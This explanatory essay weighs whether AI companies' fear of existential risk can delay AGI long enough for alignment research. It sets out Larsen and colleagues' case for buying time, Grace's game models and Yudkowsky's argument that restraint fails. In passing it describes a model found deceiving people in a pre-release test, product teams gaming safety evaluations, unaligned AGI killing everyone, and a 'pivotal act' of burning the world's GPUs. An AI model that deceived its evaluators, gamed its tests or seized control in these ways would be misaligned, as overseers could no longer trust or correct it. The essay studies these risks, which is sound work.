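# Industry concern about AI existential risk: can it buy time for alignment research?

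## What is the disagreement about?

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many who study it, believe that it could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. For more than a decade, people with this fear have tried to spread it among the leading AI companies, hoping that worried developers will move more slowly and leave more time for research on making the systems safe. The disagreement is about whether this makes the world safer or only delays the danger. Some think it helps because safety research gets years it would otherwise not have. Others think that computing power will get cheaper and methods will spread until some less careful developer builds what the careful ones put off. *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of the technology, lists a blunt version of this objection among opinions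 its author had heard: slow things down and "you’ll probably just die a few years later".

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second would include a world where people survive but AI systems permanently hold all power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" to describe AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The fear has always been mainly about future systems. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that the systems of the day could not yet cause a loss of control, though they were getting better at working on their own.

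Most of the disagreement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. AlphaZero, a program from the London company DeepMind, surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. It was still far from AGI because it could not do other intellectual work, such as drafting a contract. A single system that could do the work of a contract lawyer, a chip designer and most other people who work at a desk would qualify. The safety report described the systems of late 2025 as "jagged", meaning they excelled on difficult tests but still failed at some basic tasks.

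Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend, even when it is more capable than they are. It can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a game-playing program might train only on levels where a coin lies at the right-hand end. It collects every coin, so its builders conclude that it seeks coins. But when someone moves the coin, the program runs past it to the right. This mistake is harmless in a game, but the worry is that it could also occur in a system that can outwit the people who would have to correct it.

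Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is a prominent pessimist about alignment, even though his standard for adequate alignment is very low. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would settle for a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current techniques are not on course to achieve even this. So when he says alignment is too hard, he is not objecting to small imperfections or to philosophers' failure to agree on what human values are.

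Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. To train one leading model, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A training method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less compute to reach a given capability. In a November 2022 post on AI strategy, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez gave an example from PaLM, a Google language model. PaLM's developers reported that running certain layers in parallel made training 15% faster, which would shorten a 100-day training run to about 87 days on the same chips. Google published the technique, so other developers could use it too.

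The cost of reaching a capability is the amount of compute it takes times the price per unit. According to the safety report, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose one costs $400 million. If a better method halves the compute and cheaper chips halve the price per unit, the next developer pays $100 million for the same capability, which more organisations can afford.

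Some need not pay for training at all, because they can use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V3 models, for instance, while customers of OpenAI can reach GPT-5 only through servers that OpenAI or its partners control. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model more easily, and nobody can recall the published weights, even if the company that released them later changes its mind.

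Finally, the lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it. Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the group around OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had a lead of more than six months over competitors who cared less about safety. If so, that group could have paused for about six months before a competitor overtook it. "Leading companies" here means the few developers with the most capable models at a given time, and the membership changes.

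### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model, which is a neural network made of simple connected units. The training software shows the network billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the network gets one wrong, the software slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next fragment of text. Pre-training takes more compute than any other stage of development and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little refinement.

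Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers may train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of medical images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward sometimes comes from people's judgements of which answers are better, and sometimes from an automatic check of the answer, as with a mathematical problem or a piece of code. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

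Until the end of 2024, most gains in capability came from larger models and more pre-training compute. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A company that gave up only larger pre-training runs could still improve its existing models.

Before release, developers build the model into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters. Developers can then deploy the system to their own staff, sell access to it, or publish the model's weights. After release, they study how people use the system and update it.

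A pause is a temporary stop to some or all development, by one company or several, and its effect depends on the stage it stops. A developer that cancels a pre-training run never gets the base model. One that suspends reinforcement learning keeps the base model and can resume later. One that only withholds a release still has a finished model that its own researchers can use, and the public knows little about how companies use such models internally. But withholding a release also stops rivals from querying the model and using its outputs to train their own. This method, called distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and doesn't require access to the teacher's weights.

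### How the concern reached the companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. That March, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and three others founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. In early January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, and on 12 January it published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and DeepMind's founders.

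OpenAI followed in December 2015, with Sam Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever among its founders. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. So by the early 2020s, some of the people who worried about AGI were running AI companies.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, which called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei first under "CEOs of top AI labs". Executives from Microsoft also signed, but leaders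 from Meta did not. The signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Hassabis's two DeepMind co-founders, Legg and Suleyman, and two co-founders of xAI, Musk's AI company.

The March letter called for a pause, but the May statement proposed no measures, and none of its signatories committed to slowing down. The statement is good evidence that the heads of the leading companies were willing to voice the concern in public, but it provides no evidence that the concern would change what they built.

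### Two answers

The first answer is that concern buys useful time by postponing the date at which anyone builds dangerously capable AI. If the leaders and researchers of the top AI companies take existential risk seriously, and have concrete steps to follow, they will train fewer large models, keep more of their methods private and hold back systems that look dangerous. This gives alignment researchers more time to work, and the delay only has to last until their research is ready. Larsen and colleagues made this case in 2022 and urged many alignment researchers to switch to work that would bring about such a delay.

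The rival answer is the alignment-first argument. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that restraint by the leading companies achieves nothing lasting unless alignment is solved. On this view, restraint only postpones the deadline, because the number of actors able to build AGI keeps growing and a few cautious companies can't control the rest. The deadline could be removed only by an aligned system powerful enough to stop others from building an unaligned one, or by a halt, meaning an enforced worldwide stop that covers every actor able to build dangerous AI.

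These answers are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky thinks delay has some value. In a preface he added to the transcript of a September 2021 chat, which MIRI published, he wrote that a world that ends a year later is still better than one that ends at once. Larsen and his co-authors, for their part, do not assume that time alone makes anything safe. The two sides disagree largely about how the delay that concerned companies can produce compares with the time that alignment research needs. Persuading the companies could be decisive if the delay is longer, but if it is much shorter, persuasion would postpone the catastrophe by some years without preventing it.

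### Critics of the premise

Both answers assume that AI poses an existential risk, which some critics do not accept. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves, and so would not resist people for that reason. Others have doubted the companies' sincerity. On the day of the 2023 statement, the Los Angeles Times asked in the full headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

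AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, makes a more developed criticism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but object to the prominence of AGI and extinction in the debate. They point out that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are the personal judgements of polled experts, not observed frequencies like the results of coin tosses. If even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by all the generations that might otherwise live, the result outweighs every present concern, including human rights. They add that the focus suits AI companies because a distant catastrophe threatens no current business model.

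The point about probabilities is fair, but it counts against confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. Their objection to what they call technological determinism is more relevant to the dispute. They argue that many people, both hopeful and fearful, treat the arrival of AGI as a given and fit every other policy around it, when it should be one outcome among others that societies can promote or avoid. The alignment-first argument depends on an assumption of this kind, that if the leading companies hold back, someone else will build AGI anyway.

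## How would concern inside companies turn into extra time?

In their November 2022 post *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez said they expected AGI within 5 to 15 years and thought existing approaches to alignment would probably fail. Until a few months earlier, they had urged nearly every technical person they met to work on alignment. They now recommended making companies worried about AI risk and giving them concrete steps to take, because they expected the two together to slow companies down.

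Some of their proposals aimed to persuade, through talks, retreats and papers that demonstrate an abstract worry in a real system. The program that ran past the coin comes from one such paper. But a worried manager with no test to run or policy to adopt will probably still release the product on schedule, so other proposals gave companies something to use. Beth Barnes was leading a project to build evaluations, which are tests of whether a model is dangerous. The follow-up post, *Ways to buy time*, describes an imaginary company that asks for such a test before a release. The test reveals that the model deceives people in some situations, and the company delays the release while it looks for a fix.

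### What a worried company would do differently

Larsen and colleagues expected worried companies to do less capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) by scaling up less and looking for fewer algorithmic improvements. Some of their capabilities researchers might also move to alignment, which would slow capabilities research and speed up alignment research.

A worried company might also refuse to enlarge or deploy an existing model, most likely after a bad test result. Larsen and colleagues admitted that the main benefit of withholding a lethal model might be preventing a catastrophe, at least until someone else builds a similar model, rather than gaining time. They also thought a worried company would be more willing to use a safe but expensive method once somebody had found one. They put the chance at only about 20% that OpenAI or DeepMind would use any given one of the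 leading safety proposals if it built AGI within a few years.

The companies could also coordinate by helping each other with safety research and agreeing not to race or to deploy AGI prematurely. *Ways to buy time* gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which in 2022 contained a promise to stop competing with another project and assist it if it came close to building AGI. A commenter called Mau warned that antitrust law may forbid some such agreements, and suggested changing how governments enforce the law, or working through a standards body, where regulators tolerate more cooperation.

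In her December 2022 AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI, Katja Grace used a small game to show how fear could change a company's incentives. Two players each choose whether to build a weapon. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Whatever one player does, the other does better by building, so both build, which is the usual picture of an arms race.

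Now suppose that if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, a loss of ten units each. A player who builds alone ends up either nine units ahead or eleven behind, for an average loss of one. If neither builds, neither loses anything, so passing is better as long as the other player passes. But if the other player builds, a player loses ten units by passing and only six on average by building, so the best choice is to copy the other player.

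Grace says she made up these numbers. But if we keep her payoffs and change only the chance of doom, a player should always build when that chance is below 45% and never build when it is above 90%. In between, the right choice depends on what the rival does. A company whose leaders raised their estimate from 20% to 60% would switch from racing whatever its rivals do to stopping if they stop, which would make an agreement possible. However, leaders who put the chance of doom at 20% are already very worried by ordinary standards, and on these payoffs they would still race.

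The result depends on the setup. In a more detailed model, Grace let each player divide its effort between safety and speed, and assumed that half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. She put the chance that an unaligned AGI causes doom at 7% and assumed the rival put all its effort into speed. Even then, the best move in her example was to put all effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of winning. She concluded only that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume.

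### Publishing less

In a later discussion of the proposal, Larsen said the main thing he wanted OpenAI to do right away was stop publishing capabilities advances. A company can do this without giving up any research. Google's faster training method would have helped Google just as much if the company had kept it secret, but other developers would have had to discover it themselves.

Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in the September 2021 chat that MIRI published. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up for private gain. A company can keep a result to itself, announce it, publish a paper on how it works, release the code, or release the trained model. Each further step uses up more of the remaining time and earns the researcher more prestige. Yudkowsky thought it futile to ask everyone to act against their own careers. He wanted companies, DeepMind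 in particular, to let researchers keep a discovery secret and still get promotions and high salaries.

He also wanted secrecy within companies. If 150 employees knew an idea, he expected some of them to mention it casually to outsiders, and others to copy the work once a crisis began. He therefore proposed small groups whose results would stay hidden even from most of their colleagues. He thought this secrecy had to begin early. If a company becomes secretive only in the last months, when its system is obviously about to become an AGI, nearly everything a rival needs is already public, and the rival might need only three more months.

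Grace suggested a way to fix the incentive. A journal could check a result, announce without details that it had accepted a paper, and keep a record so the discoverer could claim priority later. She says the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged something like this in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some AI companies already held back some research. According to *Ways to buy time*, Anthropic had committed by 2022 not to publish capabilities work beyond the state of the art, partly in the hope that others would follow.

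### Had people dismissed the idea too quickly?

Trying to slow AI down was an unusual proposal in 2022. Grace complained that people around her had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI, yet thought it delusional to try to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. She had no firm view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but she objected to a double standard in which people made huge efforts to overcome huge obstacles in alignment research and treated obstacles to slowing AI as a reason to change the subject.

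She also disputed the belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Few countries pursue human cloning or human genetic modification, though no treaty requires them all to abstain, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Scientists who worked on early recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organised their own moratorium and then agreed on rules at the Asilomar conference. Sometimes a technology develops slowly even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

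These cases are good evidence that profit does not guarantee speed. They are weaker evidence for what Larsen and colleagues had in mind, because in several of them a government imposed the restraint. Asilomar is the closest match, since the researchers themselves were worried and stopped. Grace would reply that worry can influence people who don't share it. If a kind of research becomes disreputable, some people will avoid it to protect their own reputations, and local regulations may follow without a global agreement.

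### Time now and time near the end

Larsen and colleagues did not value every year of delay equally. AGI might arrive a year later because companies publish less and some capabilities researchers change jobs. Alternatively, development might continue at full speed until a company is about to deploy a model that would soon become dangerously powerful. If a test then exposes the model's bad behaviour, the company might stop for a year and warn the others.

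Either way, every alignment researcher gets another year, including people who have not yet joined the field. The year also helps with work that one person must finish before another can start. But in the late pause, researchers know what kind of system they have to align, and they can use powerful AI assistants. Larsen and colleagues guessed that a year of alignment research with such assistants could plausibly be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. This depends on the assistants helping alignment more than capabilities, or on the pause holding while researchers use them. Otherwise the assistants also bring the danger closer.

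Larsen later described how a late pause might happen. An ordinary OpenAI employee runs tests during training and notices that the model is quickly becoming vastly superhuman, as AlphaZero did at chess. The employee stops the run and shows the leadership a graph of the results. OpenAI warns DeepMind, and both companies stop scaling. They then use their roughly human-level systems to work on alignment before the next developer catches up.

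Mau pointed out that slowing down early could make a later pause impossible. If the careful companies have a six-month lead and use it up by slowing down now, they could not stop at the dangerous stage without being overtaken. They would have used their only pause when a month of research was worth relatively little. Mau therefore preferred to prepare standards and agreements that would take effect near the dangerous stage. Publishing less avoids part of this problem because it slows the followers and can lengthen the lead.

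### Is delay a better use of a researcher's time?

In the comments on the post, a reader called Emrik worked out when an alignment researcher should switch to buying time. Someone with *n* years left before AGI gives up *n* years of alignment work by switching. If the switch delays AGI by *m* years and *p* researchers can use the delay, the field gains *m* × *p* years of work. The switch is worthwhile if

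*m* × *p* > *n*.

A 2022 estimate put the number of technical alignment researchers at about 300. For someone with ten years left, the break-even delay is therefore 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days. A 1% chance of postponing AGI by three years and four months is worth the same on average. Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated a more modest return, with an hour spent on buying time yielding the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of alignment research. They were already revising the calculation when they published it.

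Another reader, Linch, shared this intuition but made a calculation that contradicted it. If there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI, then anyone trying to slow AI down was working against a group 100 times as large as the alignment field. Such a person would need to be about 100 times better at buying time than at alignment research.

The "twelve days" and "100 times" calculations describe the same task, though the first makes it sound easy and the second makes it sound absurd. If AI progress depends only on how many people work on it, postponing AGI by 12 days over ten years means removing 1/300 of their work. With 30,000 people working on AI, that is equivalent to persuading 100 capabilities researchers to quit for a decade.

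Hardly anyone could do that by persuading people to quit one at a time, but a company's decision could have the same effect. A company that employs 3,000 of the 30,000 would remove as much work by stopping for four months. Someone would break even by running a test that causes such a stop, but not by giving well-received talks that change no schedules. In practice the stop may need to be longer, because progress also depends on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

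Emrik's formula also describes only one person switching, whereas Larsen and colleagues wanted many people to switch. They thought about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on the problem and about 50% should be. With 300 researchers, that means going from 240 people to 150. In ten years, 240 people do 2,400 years of work, and 150 people would need sixteen years to do the same amount. By this measure, the 90 who switched would together have to delay AGI by six years.

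Larsen and colleagues answered that the best researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median, and they wanted those people to stay in alignment. Suppose that ten of the 240 are each worth 50 ordinary researchers. Moving 90 ordinary researchers then loses much less alignment research, and a delay of about 1.4 years makes up for it. If the delay comes near the end and is worth 5 to 10 times as much, two to three and a half months would be enough. The proposal looks good on these assumptions and poor without them, but the inequality and the late multiplier are both guesses. It also requires knowing who the best researchers are, which Larsen and colleagues conceded was extremely hard to tell even among the top 10% of junior researchers.

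The headcounts are now out of date. As of September 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 more on policy and other non-technical work, according to one count. These figures are probably too low, since the count covers people at known safety organisations and misses many academics and Chinese groups. With 600 researchers, the break-even delay for someone with ten years left falls to about six days. For someone who expects only five more years, it is about three days, but that person also has half as long to bring about the delay.

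A current figure for the people advancing capabilities is harder to find. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. That is about 28 other employees for each safety worker. This ratio is not comparable with Linch's because it leaves out every other developer and includes many employees who do not make models more capable. For instance, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found OpenAI job postings for roles in social products and a jobs platform.

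### Who has to be persuaded?

All these calculations assume that the effort delays AGI, but it might hasten it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, feared that it often would. In his experience, telling people how powerful and dangerous AGI will be mostly makes them want to help build it so that they have a say in how people use it. Musk's role in founding OpenAI is a well-known example. Habryka also worried that a movement built around persuasion would start to exaggerate, and that vague concern about safety would turn into a fight over who controls AI. He still thought that buying time might be the best use of his own efforts, but the prospect of thousands of less experienced people attempting it frightened him. *Ways to buy time* accepted many of these concerns and asked readers to get in touch before trying anything risky.

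John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had a more practical complaint, which he put to Larsen in the later discussion. He thought that people who wanted to buy time rarely asked which particular person should make which decision. A start-up that sells software to hospitals should find out who at each hospital decides what to buy and talk to that person, rather than begin with banner advertisements. Similarly, he thought, someone who wants a company to publish less should find the few people who decide what it publishes and take them through the reasoning. Making random employees more worried might do some good, but very little for the effort.

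Larsen agreed that the decision-makers mattered most, but he thought persuading other employees was still worthwhile. He could not predict which decisions would matter in a crisis, and he believed OpenAI had only about a hundred employees, so good arguments would soon reach the top. Wentworth granted that a hundred people was few enough to talk to all of them. Larsen's argument about OpenAI's size is much weaker now, because in 2026 the company planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

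Wentworth also objected that as an organisation grows, its incentives come to matter more than its members' beliefs. A company full of sincerely worried employees could therefore still behave recklessly. Everyone in a small team can see whose work is valuable, but managers in a large company reward what they can easily measure, so engineers build flashy features that win promotions and neglect bugs that are hard to explain. Wentworth thought this was difficult to avoid in any organisation of more than about ten people, even if each of them was competent.

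Larsen did not think the whole culture had to change. If everyone at a company knows that training too large a model would kill them, even a selfish employee has a reason to prevent it. He said he held this view with little confidence. The argument seems to require near-certainty about where the danger begins. An employee who thinks the next model is probably safe, and who will get a bonus if it ships, has much less reason to object.

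Wentworth's main example was testing. Once a company requires models to pass a safety evaluation before release, every product team has a reason to build models that pass, whether or not they are safe. The company can keep the tests secret, reward people who find new failures, or reward teams that hold back a model, but Wentworth expected none of these remedies to work completely. Larsen thought the problem would be even worse if several companies relied on the same tests, because nobody would know enough about all of them to notice the gaming. He hoped tests of what a model can do would be harder to game than tests of whether it behaves well, though companies would have the same motive to get around them. Wentworth thought restraint in publishing was easier to enforce, since outsiders can see when a company publishes a capabilities advance.

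## Why might restraint by the leading companies not be enough?

By the time Larsen and his co-authors proposed buying time, Yudkowsky had already explained why he expected restraint to fail. He did so in the September 2021 chat that MIRI published, and again in points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, his numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He wrote neither text as a formal argument, but the reasoning comes down to four premises:

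1. The chips that could run an AGI are all over the world, and the methods for building one keep improving and spreading.
2. So once one developer can build a dangerous AGI, others will be able to do the same within three months to two years, and their number will keep growing.
3. At least one of these developers will run an unaligned system at full power, and it will kill everyone.
4. Aligning an AGI that is powerful enough to stop them takes longer than the lead.

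If the first three premises are true, restraint by the leading companies postpones the catastrophe but does not prevent it. The fourth premise explains why Yudkowsky was so gloomy. A careful company in the lead could build an aligned AGI that stops everyone else, but he thought it would lose its lead first.

### How the followers arrive

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies, universities and hobbyists already own. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for AGI every year, a developer with 1/32 of the leader's compute could build it five years after the leader did. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

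In the chat he described how this might happen. DeepMind gets AGI first and sensibly does not turn it up to a dangerous level. If nobody steals the code, a second developer gets there about a year later. If that is Anthropic, it might hold back too. But after two years the technology starts to reach Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists at home, and intelligence agencies that steal copies from one another, and he could not see how the world would survive after that.

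The range of three months to two years depends largely on secrecy. He gave three months for a leader that becomes secretive only at the very end. Two years is close to the best he could imagine, since he said he did not know how to hold back the next competitor any longer. A thief might need almost no time to catch up. Neither text supports these intervals with measurements, so premise 2 was a guess about a technology that did not yet exist.

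### Why one careless developer would be enough

Yudkowsky pictured an AGI that becomes more capable when given more compute. For a long time after it first exists, nobody has aligned it well enough to run it safely at full capability. The first three groups to get the system might limit its compute, but he expected the fourth to increase it. In one of his examples, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal the code. China and Russia decide not to run it, but France passes it to three French companies, and everybody dies. Fear of such a race could also make the original developer hurry and cause the same disaster.

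A participant in the chat objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI. People want the benefits of automated intelligence, so perhaps a careful developer could provide those and remove their reason to build their own. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would happily build a system he considers unaligned because they would think it exciting or profitable and would not expect it to destroy the world. On this view, the danger comes from people who disagree about the risk, even if they are not malicious.

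The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. If each has a 90% chance of holding back, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them do is 59% for five developers and 12% for twenty. This is why Yudkowsky took little comfort from the first company's good intentions.

He could be wrong for two reasons. If persuasion raised each developer's chance of holding back to 99%, the same calculation would give an 82% chance that all twenty would hold back. Developers also do not decide independently. One frightening accident might convince most of them, or a government might regulate every developer in its territory, and then each additional developer would add much less risk.

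### Why the leader might not finish in time

Yudkowsky treats alignment as possible in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the methods that really work would turn out to be simple. Without the textbook, researchers have to discover those methods by trial and error. They can experiment on weak systems as often as they like, but the first system that could kill everyone must already be aligned when they run it, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky thought that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single try with no deadline would be a terrible threat by historical standards, and he thinks humanity faces both a deadline and a single try.

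Yudkowsky told the chat that the main difficulty was technical. Even if a handful of AGI projects cooperated perfectly, he said, they could not stop somebody else from building AGI soon afterwards. A handful of major governments could not stop it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. A participant said this sounded like a coordination problem, because humanity as a whole was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he was not considering a humanity with a collective telepathic mind. He had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but he was sure Earth would never do that.

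So he calls the problem technical because he has already given up on the political solution. Someone who thinks a worldwide agreement is very hard but possible could accept all his technical claims and still call the problem one of coordination. Bensinger's later *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023) argues that the case for expecting catastrophe does not need strong claims about society. That may be true of the danger from an unaligned AGI, but it is less true of the case against restraint, because premise 3, that some developer will run the system anyway, is partly a claim about how people behave.

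### The pivotal act

Even if a careful leader aligns an AGI, another developer may catch up and build an unaligned one a few months later. Yudkowsky argues that the leader must therefore carry out a pivotal act, his term for a large action that uses the aligned AGI to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs with tiny machines that the AGI designs.

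He does not recommend this. The machines would have to hunt for chips in an extremely complicated environment, which would make the system needlessly hard to align. He chose the example because it only slightly overstates the power a pivotal act needs, and because he thought anything he might seriously propose would be too far outside acceptable political opinion. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help align a system that could shut down every GPU. Often the proposed AI could never do anything so powerful, or the method would not keep it safe if it could.

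A company could avoid the danger by building only weak AI, but Yudkowsky points out that this would not stop Facebook's lab from destroying the world six months later. People would like to find a weak pivotal act, something an AI could do to stop all the other projects while being too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky says there isn't one. People can't stop every AGI project by themselves, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would stop them. The AI would therefore have to do something that people could not work out how to do, and he thinks any AI capable of that is dangerous unless someone has aligned it. He compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which avoids a meltdown only while its safety design keeps working.

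This argument seems too quick, because the fact that people cannot do something today does not show that only a dangerous AI could help them do it. Some tasks need no superhuman insight and are out of reach only because they take too much labour. Inspecting every large data centre in the world might be one of them. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than a human inspector could make the work much cheaper. Governments would still have to let the inspectors in, so this may not be enough to stop every AGI project.

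A participant in the chat with Yudkowsky made a related proposal to buy time by using AI only on well-specified problems, restricting what it could do, and approving its actions only when people understood why they were good. Yudkowsky agreed that such an AI could be harmless, like one that draws pictures of cats, but said that nothing it could do would save the world. The participant then suggested using AI to speed up, one step at a time, work that people already knew how to check, until they could design advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected this to take far too long, and said the careful method would still be about 50 years of ordinary research away when China ended the world with code built the easy way and stolen from DeepMind.

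### What "alignment must come first" could mean

People who accept this argument sometimes summarise it as "alignment must come first". That could mean that restraint achieves nothing lasting without alignment, that people should work on alignment instead of trying to persuade companies, or that nobody should build more powerful systems until alignment is solved. The premises support some of these claims better than others.

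These arguments most strongly support the claim that restraint alone achieves nothing lasting. If capable developers keep appearing and one of them will eventually run an unaligned system, a pause by the present leaders doesn't change the outcome. Point 4 of *AGI Ruin* allows one exception, a worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), a later numbered version of the case, concludes that early AGI will very probably kill everyone unless there is a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reader defending point 4 took it to mean that people can delay AGI but not necessarily stop it for good, since someone in a small country with enough GPUs could eventually build it. The same reader thought a treaty would help a great deal.

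The four premises do not imply that people should work on alignment instead of persuading companies. Suppose the leading company is two years ahead and needs three years to align an AGI that can carry out a pivotal act. Earlier alignment research could close that one-year gap, but an agreement that delayed the followers by a year would work just as well. Which is the better use of someone's time depends on how much alignment progress or delay they could achieve, and the premises don't address that.

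Yudkowsky's own comments in the chat also make this claim hard to defend. When a participant asked whether to prioritise alignment or slowing the next competitor, he suggested several things people could try with the companies and governments, though he wanted them to talk to him first. For example, national security officials might explain to their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code is as bad as launching a full nuclear attack, and more companies might agree to keep their research secret. He added that none of this would save anyone without progress on alignment, but asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment when he wasn't sure what to try himself. He thought most alignment work was fake, pointless or predictable, and that more money would not obviously help because it would produce more low-quality work. If he is right, moving people from outreach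 to alignment research might achieve very little.

Yudkowsky was much more critical when a participant asked about making the public afraid of AGI research so that every project became harder. He asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for if everyone died at the end. He also worried that frightened people might shut down the project that could use a breakthrough in alignment, or that officials might decide their own government had to get AGI first. The participant replied that public opposition had probably slowed human genetic engineering by more than three months. Yudkowsky thought that case supported his worry, since the opposition had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and had driven the research into other countries. His objections are a reason to be careful about mass campaigns, but they have little bearing on private conversations with the head of a company.

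The last claim is that nobody should build more powerful systems until alignment is solved. If this rule covers every developer in the world and can be enforced, it is the exception that Yudkowsky allowed in point 4. He thought it hopeless in 2021 and 2022, but supported a worldwide halt in 2023. If only the leading companies follow the rule, the premises imply that it will fail. It would also prevent the most careful developers from building the aligned AGI that was supposed to carry out the pivotal act.

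### What Yudkowsky grants

In the preface he added to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky conceded that a year's delay is better than none. He wrote it after Andrew Critch, another existential risk researcher, reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it is impossible won't try. He also wrote that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him to prefer coordinating to destroying the world. He was pessimistic about what happens after the technology spreads beyond them.

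He therefore advised anyone who did not want to destroy the world to consider joining forces with Hassabis, or whoever else was in the lead and seemed to feel the same way, and not to be "too picky", even if this gained only a year. He added, "Maybe the horse will sing," referring to an old story in which a condemned man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing. The man reasons that a lot can happen in a year, and that the horse might even learn.

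Yudkowsky said in the same chat that alignment would take a miracle, and that even after the miracle there would be a minimum amount of work to do. If an unexpected idea could make alignment possible, an extra year gives people more time to have the idea and use it. The value of the delay then depends on how likely such an idea is, so delay isn't necessarily useless.

### Replies to the argument

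In the comments on Yudkowsky's list, a reader quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, as saying of point 4, "This is just answering a particular bad plan." That plan is for everyone to decide not to build AGI. Hubinger doesn't deny any of the four premises in this remark, but he questions whether they matter to people who have some other plan.

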